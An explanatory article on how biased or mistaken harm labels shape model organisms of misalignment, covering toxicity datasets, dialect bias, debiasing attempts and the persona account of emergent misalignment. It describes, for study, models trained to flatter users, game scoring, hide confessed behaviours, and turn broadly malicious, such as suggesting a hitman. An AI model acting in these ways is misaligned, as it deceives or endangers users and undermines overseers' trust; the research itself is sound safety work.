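# How annotation bias in training data shapes what a misbehaving model organism learns

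## Model organisms and the labels used to train them

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a particular way, such as by flattering users, giving dangerous medical advice or being secretly loyal to a government, so that they can study the behaviour. Training one requires examples of the misbehaviour, and researchers often rely on annotators, who may be people or models, to label which texts are harmful. Annotators make mistakes, disagree with one another, and some wrongly label text as rude because it is in a dialect they do not speak. A model organism trained on their labels may learn these flaws along with the harmful behaviour, and may then behave differently from how the researchers intended.

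### What researchers use model organisms for

The term "model organism" comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) recounts that the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list in 2000, which included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish. An animal that stands in for humans has to resemble them only in the processes under study. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) apply the term to AI models engineered to show one specific failure. They worked with 108 of them, made from open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Some confirm a user's wrong arithmetic, some exploit the way a task is scored, and some rely on misleading cues in restaurant reviews. The rest show emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

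The research programme dates from 2023, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the case for it in Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The failures they feared most involved AI systems that deceive the people who train them. Almost nobody had observed such a failure, and a model that deceives well will also evade tests for deception. They therefore proposed to begin by deliberately making models deceptive. Researchers could then vary the training to find out what causes the failure, and try out methods for detecting or removing it. Hubinger and colleagues also argued that clear demonstrations could persuade laboratories and governments to act together, much as scientific agreement about the ozone layer eased the way to the Montreal Protocol.

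"Model Organisms of Misalignment" sets out a scale of realism on which the early organisms were expected to rank low. At the bottom, a model misbehaves because someone explicitly trained or prompted it to, which proves only that the behaviour is possible. Further up, the behaviour appears under special conditions that favour it, then under ordinary training, and finally under training designed to prevent it. The paper proposes starting with heavy "spoonfeeding" and reducing it step by step. It also notes that misbehaviour installed on purpose might work differently inside the model from misbehaviour that arises by itself, so a remedy for one might fail on the other. It therefore recommends building organisms in many different ways and trusting the conclusions that hold across all of them. Such a programme would also have to vary the source of the harm labels.

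How realistic a model organism needs to be depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism*, a post from June 2026, distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible to test a safety method. Natural organisms show how a failure could arise in a plausible training process. Constructed organisms have the feared property because researchers optimised for it directly. Labelling habits matter most for the natural type, since developers of ordinary models also depend on annotators.

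### How training installs a behaviour

Most model organisms are made by briefly training a finished chat model further. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example texts by raising the probability it assigns to each word, or piece of a word, given the ones before. In symbols, it lowers the sum of −log p(next piece | prompt and earlier pieces). This formula doesn't include how sure anyone was that an example was harmful, so a harmless comment that an annotator wrongly labelled as abuse counts as much as real abuse of the same length.

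Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each answer y, let r(y) be the logarithm of the probability that the model in training gives to y, minus the logarithm of the probability that the original model gave to it. DPO then lowers

−log σ(β[r(better) − r(worse)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the original model acts as an anchor. The model moves towards the answer marked as better and away from the other relative to where it began. If the annotator marked the wrong one, the push goes the wrong way.

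Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, used both supervised fine-tuning and preference training (DPO) to install the same biases in models that answer medical exam questions, such as recommending aggressive treatment because the patient is young. For each bias, they had 1,500 questions in which the patient had the relevant trait and 500 in which the trait was absent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to give the biased answer on the 1,500 and the original answer on the 500. In preference training, the biased answer was labelled "better" on the 1,500 and "worse" on the 500. Among models that had acquired the bias adequately, those trained with DPO stayed closer to the original model in medical accuracy, by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 means no loss. The resulting organism therefore depends on the training method as well as the labels.

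### How annotators make a harm label

A toxicity dataset is a collection of texts labelled for rude, abusive or hateful language. Its makers write instructions that define what counts, for example any comment likely to drive a reasonable person out of a discussion. Several annotators then judge each text separately. The makers usually combine their answers by majority vote, though some keep the share of annotators who found the text toxic. A majority vote hides how much the annotators agreed, since a comment that all five found hateful gets the same label as one that only three of the five did.

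Taking a majority vote among annotators removes some mistakes. If three annotators each err on 10% of texts, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. The calculation fails when they tend to err on the same texts, because voting doesn't remove an error that most of them make.

To find out how far annotators agree, the simplest measure is the percentage of texts to which two of them gave the same label. It flatters them when harm is rare, as two people who almost always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula as

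κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators read 100 comments. Ana marks 20 as harmful and Ben marks 10, including 5 that Ana also marked. They agree on those 5 and on the 75 that neither marked, so the observed agreement is 80%. By chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of comments and both say "harmless" on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, for an expected agreement of 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. That is a poor result, consistent with their agreeing on only 5 of the 25 comments that at least one of them marked as harmful. If each had marked half the comments as harmful, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

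Percent agreement and kappa can each be misleading when read alone. Critics say percentages overstate agreement and kappa understates it, so some researchers in other fields report both, as in *Assessing human–nature connection*, a 2026 study of a tool for rating wetlands.

### Error, bias and disagreement

Wrong or contested labels come about in different ways, with different consequences for a model trained on them.

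A label error is random when its probability does not depend on the features of the text. For example, a tired annotator might hit the wrong key on one comment in fifty, regardless of what the comment contains.

Annotation bias is a pattern of wrong or skewed labels that correlates with a feature of the text or the annotator, such as dialect or political belief. For example, an annotator who does not know African American English (AAE), a variety common among but not limited to African Americans, may read a friendly message between two AAE speakers as hostile. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts labelled harmful) across dialects. If annotators flag 20% of harmless messages in AAE but 5% of those in other varieties, a model trained on the labels could learn to associate AAE with harm.

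Annotator disagreement occurs when annotators give the same text different labels, whether or not any of them is mistaken. A joke about religion may offend a believer and amuse a lapsed one, and labelling more carefully won't make them agree. Disagreement can turn into bias when the labels are combined. If four of the five annotators come from one group, a majority vote will settle every disagreement between that group and the fifth annotator in the group's favour, and the finished dataset will contain no record of the disagreement.

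Kappa is of limited help in telling carelessness from honest disagreement, because both lower it. A prejudice that all the annotators share can raise it, since they then agree on the wrong answer, so a high kappa doesn't prove that a dataset is free of bias.

### Where labels enter an organism

Labels first affect a model organism through the choice of training texts. If researchers fine-tune on everything that annotators called toxic, the annotators have in effect specified what the model should learn. Selection can cause misbehaviour even when every label is right, because of the examples it leaves out. To make a model that flatters users, Africa and Mani used conversations in which the user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The user was always correct in the training texts, and the researchers then tested whether the model would confirm wrong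 answers too.

Labels also enter when a person or a reward model marks the better of two answers. A reward model learns from such choices to score answers, and the main model is then trained to score highly, so a bias in the reward model affects every answer it scores. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, considered four ways of writing a quirk into an existing preference dataset, including label flipping, which swaps which answer counts as better. Annotators accidentally do the same when their mistakes follow some feature of the text.

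Language models also do this labelling. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), one model identified the conversations in which an organism had confessed its hidden behaviour, and another rewrote them without the confession. One version of the training used the rewritten conversations as good examples and the originals as bad ones, so the automatic annotator's labels influenced what the organism learned to conceal.

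Labels are applied last when the finished model is graded, usually by an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) followed the standard method. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, sampled 30 answers to each, and had GPT-4o-mini score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of all 240 answers that scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence, so each answer the judge misclassifies changes the rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Africa and Mani list remaining judge error among the limits of their own measurements.

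Researchers seldom check the labels used to train model organisms. Wang and colleagues tabulated what eleven earlier works had measured. All eleven reported how often the target behaviour appears, and some also reported general knowledge, chat ability, or how natural the model's reasoning and internal activity look. The table has no column for label quality.

### The kinds of training data in use

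Annotators have more influence over labelled toxic comments than over other kinds of training data. The closest thing to a model organism trained on such comments comes from research on detoxification, which tries to stop language models from producing abuse. Researchers fine-tune a model on comments that annotators marked as toxic and call it an "anti-expert". While another model generates text, they lower the probability of the words that the anti-expert favours. They built the anti-expert as a tool, not to study it, but they deliberately trained it to be toxic, and annotators decided which comments counted as toxic.

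Question-and-answer safety datasets pair each request with one or more answers that annotators have ranked or marked as safe or unsafe. Developers collect this data to make models safer, but a researcher can use it to make a model less safe by training on the unsafe answers. Labelling answers is harder than labelling comments because the annotator must judge each answer in the context of the request. For example, a question about explosives followed by a refusal is a harmless exchange.

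Synthetic data are training examples written by a language model. For model organisms, they are typically bad medical, legal or financial advice, or code with security holes that the answer does not mention. Nobody needs to label these texts one by one, because the instruction to write something harmful serves as the label. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a description of the misbehaviour, some hand-written examples and a list of details to vary, and wrote matching good and bad responses. Human judgement enters through the few people who wrote the description and the examples.

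Annotation can also influence a dataset through filtering. Vetter and colleagues trained on subtly harmful advice written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The dataset excluded openly harmful answers and any that safety classifiers flagged. If those classifiers had a bias, it would have affected which bad advice remained, though this is an inference that the experiment was not designed to test.

Synthetic data were the most common training data for model organisms in 2025 and 2026. Vetter and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that language models had generated every dataset known to induce emergent misalignment. Szablewski and colleagues describe the current standard as supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations or on synthetic documents about the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their 56 organisms this way, using either 6,000 model-written conversations, half of them ordinary, or 40,000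 synthetic documents for each behaviour. Wang and colleagues started from real exam questions to train medical biases, but GPT-5.2 wrote the training examples. Direct evidence on organisms built from biased human labels is therefore scarce, and much of what researchers know about annotation bias comes from classifiers and reward models.

There are three possible views of how much the labels matter. The first is that an organism learns what its annotators objected to, so their mistakes and prejudices become part of its misbehaviour. The second draws on *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), which explains that bad examples strengthen a malicious character the model already acquired in its original training. This character is visible in the model as persona features, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to a kind of character.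 If so, errors in single labels should change little. The third is that an organism's value as a test bed depends less on where its data came from than on checks of the finished model, such as the tests of instruction-following and coherent preferences in Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*.

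## The first view: the model learns what its annotators objected to

According to the first view, a harm label records that an annotator read a text and objected to it, usually without knowing who wrote it or to whom.

Some of the people who built and audited toxicity datasets have described them this way. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues wrote in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) that their classifications "tend to reflect our own subjective biases". Sap, Card and colleagues concluded in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that "text alone does not determine offensiveness", because the speaker's dialect and identity also matter. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), attributed annotators' shared biases to the prejudices of their society.

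All of them were writing about classifiers, which read a text and return a label. A model organism writes text, so applying their findings to organisms is an inference. Bayes' rule shows how it would work. A classifier learns how probable the label is given the text. An organism fine-tuned on everything that annotators called toxic learns how probable each text is given the label:

P(text | toxic) = P(toxic | text) × P(text) / P(toxic).

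If annotators often mistake friendly messages in AAE for abuse, the first factor on the right rises for those messages, and they make up more of the organism's training set. The second factor is how common such messages were in the collection before anyone labelled it. What the organism learns therefore depends on how researchers gathered the texts as well as how annotators judged them.

### Two collections of labelled tweets

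Much of the evidence comes from two Twitter datasets. For the first, Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a public list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 users who had tweeted a listed term, downloaded those users' 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained such terms. Workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive language that was not hate speech, or neither. The researchers told them to consider context and warned that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. At least three workers labeled each tweet, and the dataset uses the majority label.

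The released version of this keyword dataset has 24,783 tweets, with 1,430 labelled hate speech, 19,190 offensive and 4,163 neither. If a researcher combines the first two labels into a "toxic" training set, 93% of its tweets are labelled offensive rather than hate speech. Many of those contain swearing or sexist words, and some quote rap lyrics. A model organism trained on this set to be hateful might well learn to be foul-mouthed instead.

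The hate speech label has its own bias. Workers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but demeaning words for women as only offensive, so an organism trained only on tweets with that label would get few examples of sexism. Some labels also look like mistakes. One tweet labeled "hate speech" called curiosity a bitch, and Davidson and colleagues suspect workers took Curiosity for a person. Another criticized the name of the Redskins, an American football team, as racist. The researchers think workers skimmed such tweets and picked out the words that looked hateful.

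Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, wanted a sample closer to ordinary Twitter, where they estimated that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. They collected 32 million tweets over eleven days in 2017 and drew most of their dataset from these at random. To include enough abuse to learn from, they added tweets that an automatic tool scored as strongly negative and that contained at least one offensive word. These "boosted" tweets made up an eighth of the total. When annotators judged an equal mix of random and boosted tweets, almost half of all judgements were "abusive" or "hateful", and the random tweets accounted for only about 4 percentage points of that.

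Founta and colleagues began with seven labels. They had 10 to 20 workers label each of 88 tweets already marked as inappropriate, and the workers mostly disagreed about which kind of inappropriate each tweet was. The researchers then merged "offensive", "aggressive" and "abusive" into one label, dropped "cyberbullying", and kept "hateful", "spam" and "normal". In the next trial, at least four of five workers agreed on almost 70% of the tweets, which the researchers attributed largely to the simpler task. In the full dataset, the figure was 56%. Nearly half of the workers came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States. In their 2019 audit, Davidson and colleagues criticised Founta and colleagues for not considering whether this affected the labels, or whether the workers knew English well enough.

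### Labels that follow dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether the labels in these two datasets correlate with dialect. Neither dataset recorded dialect, so they estimated it with a model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The model uses the words in a tweet to calculate the probability that it is in AAE, and the probability that it is in "white-aligned" English, the language typical of tweets from mostly white areas. The table gives the correlation between the AAE probability and each label, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The mixed dataset is the larger released version of Founta and colleagues' dataset.

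| Dataset | Label | Tweets | Correlation with AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword (2017) | Hate speech | 1,430 | −0.057 |
| Keyword (2017) | Offensive | 19,190 | 0.420 |
| Keyword (2017) | Neither | 4,163 | −0.414 |
| Mixed (2018) | Hateful | 4,965 | 0.141 |
| Mixed (2018) | Abusive | 27,150 | 0.355 |
| Mixed (2018) | Spam | 14,030 | −0.102 |
| Mixed (2018) | None of these | 53,851 | −0.307 |

In the keyword dataset, AAE is associated with the "offensive" label but hardly at all with "hate speech". The choice of label could therefore matter a good deal to someone building a model organism, because the full "toxic" portion contains an excess of AAE and the 1,430 hateful tweets do not.

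Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the keyword dataset had a false positive rate for "offensive" of 46.3% on AAE tweets and 9.0% on white-aligned ones. The one trained on the mixed dataset had false positive rates for "abusive" of 26.0% and 4.5%. The first classifier also labelled as harmless 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as hateful or offensive, but only 1.1% of such tweets in AAE. On a separate collection of tweets by people who had stated their race, it labelled tweets by African American authors offensive about 1.5 times as often as tweets by white authors. The false positive rates compare the classifier with the annotators, so they measure how far the model exaggerated a pattern in its training data, not how often the annotators were wrong.

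The 2019 audit found the same tendency in five Twitter datasets, including these two. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each, using counts of words and short phrases, and ran it on tweets from users who mostly wrote AAE and from users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier gave AAE tweets the negative label significantly more often. The one trained on the keyword dataset labelled 17.3% of AAE tweets offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned tweets. The other two comparisons were both for the label "racism". One showed no difference and the other went the opposite way, but those classifiers labelled at most 0.3% of either group's tweets as racist. The annotators' expertise didn't obviously help, since the classifier trained on a dataset labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists still flagged AAE tweets as sexist about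 twice as often as white-aligned tweets.

Correlations like these can't prove that anyone misjudged a tweet, since the AAE tweets in a dataset might really be ruder. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that kept the tweets the same and changed only what annotators knew. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five ratings of each under three conditions, with different workers in each condition. One group saw the tweet alone. Another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers rated whether the tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally, answering "no" (0), "maybe" (0.5) or "yes" (1) to each question.

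When workers had no information about dialect or race, their mean answer on whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone was 0.55. The mean was 0.44 both for workers told the dialect and for those given the prompt about race. The share of outright "yes" answers fell from 42.5% to 33.1% with the dialect information and to 30.1% with the prompt about race. Workers' answers on whether they were offended themselves changed less. The mean fell from 0.33 to 0.25 with the prompt about race, and the dialect information made no significant difference.

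This is the best evidence for the first view because the wording of the tweets cannot explain the change, but it is limited. After this kind of prompting, which psychologists call priming, the average rating was still four-fifths of what it had been. The lower ratings are also not necessarily correct, since, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, people who don't want to seem prejudiced may hold back. Three-quarters of their workers described themselves as white.

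### What annotators believe

Annotators' opinions also affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked participants in the United States about their beliefs and compared the answers with their ratings of how offensive and how racist various posts were. In the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, of which five had anti-Black content, five were in African American English and five contained ordinary swear words. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post.

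In the first study, people's beliefs strongly predicted how they rated the anti-Black posts. The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). People who considered hate speech harmful found them more racist (0.53), while those who valued the freedom to say offensive things found them less racist (−0.47), as did conservatives (−0.44). Traditionalism was the best predictor of how offensive people found swearing (0.25).

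The effects on AAE posts were much weaker. In the first study, annotators with more racist beliefs rated the posts as slightly more racist (a correlation of 0.09), but none of the beliefs predicted how offensive people found the posts. In the second study, which also included AAE posts with swearing and slurs, conservatives rated AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist, and traditionalists rated them as more offensive. Annotators' race did not affect these ratings in either study, though the researchers had expected white annotators to rate AAE as more toxic than Black annotators did. Recruiting more Black annotators might therefore do little by itself to correct the labels. The researchers recommend recruiting people who speak AAE or who know that its characteristic words are not toxic in themselves.

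If the same effects occurred in a dataset for building model organisms, annotators with racist beliefs would leave some anti-Black texts out of the harmful set and add some harmless texts in African American English. Judging by the correlations, the first error seems larger, though discussions of annotation bias focus more on the second. The studies may overstate both, because their annotators gave personal impressions by design, without the detailed definitions that many dataset makers supply.

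Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators' beliefs are reflected in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings given by people who scored high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those given by people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

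### False signals from identity words

A classifier can learn an unwanted rule even if every label is right. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, worked with 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Their early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. If about 10% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Treating the word as a sign of toxicity would then be right more often than not, and the classifier had too few harmless examples containing it to learn better.

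If an organism were trained on the toxic comments, by contrast, 3% of its examples would contain "gay", probably often as an insult, and it would learn to use the word as abusive commenters do. That is not an error if the aim was to reproduce abuse. It would be an error if the organism also turned hostile whenever a user mentioned being gay, or if the researchers took the frequency of such insults on Wikipedia for a general feature of toxic models. Dixon and colleagues studied neither possibility because they trained only classifiers.

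### Sampling or annotators

The dialect pattern could come from the choice of texts as well as from the people who labelled them. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes sampling bias from annotation bias and treats false signals from particular words as a consequence of both.

Sampling clearly matters in the keyword dataset. Some Hatebase terms are everyday words among AAE speakers, and Twitter users wrote them far more often than other terms on the list. A search for listed terms therefore returned many AAE tweets, and it selected them for words that annotators were likely to find offensive. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) found that 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion of this dataset had a toxic label, compared with 71% in the mixed dataset, which left only 49 harmless AAE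 tweets in the test portion. The 46.3% false positive rate reported for the same dataset probably also rests on few tweets, so the existence of a gap between dialects is more certain than its exact size.

Davidson and colleagues repeated their 2019 comparison using only tweets that contained the same word, to separate vocabulary from dialect. One such word was the n-word spelled with a final "-a", which many African Americans use casually. Among tweets with this word, the classifier trained on the keyword dataset labeled AAE tweets offensive 1.2 times as often as white-aligned ones, down from 2.7 times without the restriction. It flagged 58% of these AAE tweets as hate speech and 65% of the white-aligned ones, reversing the earlier difference. Among tweets containing "bitch", however, the classifier trained on the mixed dataset flagged AAE tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned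 ones, a wider gap than before. Differences in vocabulary therefore account for much of the pattern, but not all of it.

The problem persists in newer tools. Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested six toxicity and sentiment tools on YouTube and Twitter data and on two collections of spoken interviews, with statistical controls for grammar, word categories and meaning. Most of the tools were still biased against AAE expressions. Because Resende tested finished tools, the results can't show whether the bias came from sampling, annotators or elsewhere.

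The dialect measure is another weak point. The model that estimates dialect relies on words, and annotators may find some of the words it associates with AAE offensive, which would inflate the correlation. Its estimates are also a poor stand-in for race. They correlate with authors' self-reported race at only 0.21, partly because many African Americans don't use AAE in every tweet, or at all.

Some of the comparisons also assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues acknowledge this and add that testing the assumption would take a deep understanding of the norms around swearing. The assumption affects the results on unlabelled tweets, where a higher rate of flags counts as bias only if the true rates are equal. The priming experiment does not depend on it, because it compared ratings of the same tweets.

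Together, the results suggest that sampling and vocabulary contributed more than annotators' misreadings to the link between AAE and "offensive" in the keyword dataset, although none of these studies measured the two shares directly. For an organism, the immediate effect of either cause would be more AAE among the harmful examples. The remedies differ, because better annotators can remove wrong labels but can't correct a collection in which nearly all the AAE came from a search for offensive words.

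### Attempts to repair the data

One remedy is to add harmless texts. For the identity words with the most lopsided use, Dixon and colleagues added sentences from Wikipedia articles until comments containing those words were toxic no more often than comments in general. This took 4,620 additions. They measured the remaining bias by adding up, over all identity words t, the gap between the false positive rate for that word and the overall rate:

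Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random sentences left it at 77.72. Overall performance hardly changed. This is an easy and useful improvement for a classifier, but it would not help an organism trained only on the toxic comments, because all the added sentences are harmless. Similarly, *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022) reports that balancing the training data for gender made classifiers fairer.

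Another approach is to leave the data unchanged and try to stop the classifier from using dialect. Xia and colleagues trained a second network to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation, while training the classifier to make that prediction fail. On the mixed dataset, the false positive rate for abuse in AAE tweets fell from 20.9% to 17.7%. On the keyword dataset, the false positive rate for offensive language rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. They attribute this increase to the very small number of harmless AAE tweets available.

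Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared several such methods with relabelling, using the mixed dataset. They had the language model GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the label. They did this for 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% on average.

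A classifier trained on the corrected labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on tweets in African American English, down from 16.8%. The best of the other methods, which trained only on the third of the data that a model found hardest to learn, reached 13.7%. Relabelling also narrowed the racial gap more on tweets by users whose race was known. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American users and 7.2% of those by white users, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. Relabelling reduced the gap to 3.7 points, while training on the hardest third left it at 5.3.

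These gains are only partial. Garg and colleagues judge that methods for reducing bias in toxicity detection have worked less well than researchers expected. Zhou and colleagues present their relabelling as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of African American English. The study's test labels came from the same annotators as its training labels, so its false positive rates are uncertain.

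For model organisms, it matters whether a method changes the data or only the classifier. Teaching a classifier to ignore dialect leaves every mislabelled tweet in place for anyone who later trains on the toxic part. Relabelling would remove some of them, but in this case 88% of the toxic AAE tweets would stay in the training set. Many of those may be abusive, while others may have stayed because the classifier that judged the rewritten versions had learned from the original annotators' labels.

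## The second view: the model learns a character, whatever the errors in single labels

A language model learns in pretraining to continue texts by many kinds of writer, so it can imitate a nurse, a lawyer or a con artist. According to the second view, fine-tuning mainly changes which of these characters the model plays. The training examples are evidence about which character is speaking, and a few wrongly labelled texts weaken that evidence without favouring a different character.

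In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) consider a training example with request x and answer y. They ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and predict that training on the example makes the assistant more like that character. They use this to explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Both would be natural for a nineteenth-century speaker.

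Bayes' rule expresses the reasoning:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(y₁ | x₁, character) × P(y₂ | x₂, character) × …

Suppose a harmful answer is twice as likely to come from a malicious speaker as from a careful one, and a harmless answer is half as likely. A hundred harmful examples then multiply the odds in favour of the malicious speaker by 2¹⁰⁰. If ten of the hundred are really harmless texts that an annotator mislabelled, the factor is 2⁸⁰, which still favours the malicious speaker. This shows why scattered errors should affect how strongly a model learns a character more than which character it learns. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this exact calculation, however, and the share of bad examples does affect how misaligned a model becomes. The argument also fails if the mislabelled texts have something in common, such as a dialect, because they then provide evidence for a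 different speaker.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow examples

The main evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported in 2025 and analysed further in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, January 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security hole, given without further comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On a wider set of 48 questions the rate was 6%, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

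Betley and colleagues then trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security holes, for purposes such as teaching. This model did not become broadly misaligned in the same way. They concluded that the intent the assistant appears to have matters, not only the content of its answers. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. An annotator who checked only the code would have labeled both datasets identically, yet the resulting models behaved differently.

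Betley and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but did not show the broad misbehaviour of the insecure-code models, which usually still refused openly harmful requests. If a researcher trains an organism on the answers that annotators marked unsafe in a question-and-answer safety dataset, and most of those answers comply with harmful requests, the organism may become obedient rather than malicious. This is an inference, since the experiment did not use annotated data.

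The effect can appear with data that hardly any annotator would mark as harmful. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed the instruction from the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on these sequences gave misaligned answers, most often when the test question was formatted like the training data. Models fine-tuned on sequences written without the instruction gave almost none.

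The first openly available organisms of this kind were hard to study. The most misaligned one, built from a coding model with 32 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. In 2025 other researchers had GPT-4o write three datasets that paired innocent questions with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports. Organisms trained on these gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent.

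The researchers also checked whether these organisms only repeated what they had been taught. They had LLM judges score how much each answer referred to medicine, finance, sport or code. Of the misaligned answers from the sports organism, 90% were not about sport, and the medical organism did not favour medicine, so the misbehaviour had spread well beyond the training topic. All the organisms often mentioned money, partly because some test questions invite it, such as one about making a quick buck. These results show that narrow examples can imply a character. They don't show that the character survives an annotator's mistakes, because every answer in these datasets was meant to be bad.

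### The toxic persona feature

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, some trace of that character should be visible inside the model before and after training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a trace in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal activity while the model processed ordinary text from its original training data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

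To make the comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on the same 44 prompts and calculated how much the average activity of each of 2.1 million features had risen. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it began to misbehave. They weakened the most effective ones in the misaligned models to see whether those models improved. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Finally, the researchers looked up which texts most strongly activated each of the ten.

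The most powerful of them responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, such as quotations from villains, but also to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by having it play a persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they strengthened it, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil character. Across the datasets they examined, the change in this one feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Its activation had already risen when only 5% of the training answers were bad, a level at which the tests did not yet show any misbehaviour.

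Results from reinforcement learning also support this view. In this kind of training, the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each, which carries far less information than a worked example. Rewarding bad advice still made models broadly misaligned, which suggests that the character was already in them beforehand. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

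Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Human-written documents did not reliably produce the effect. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence for anyone who works with human comments.

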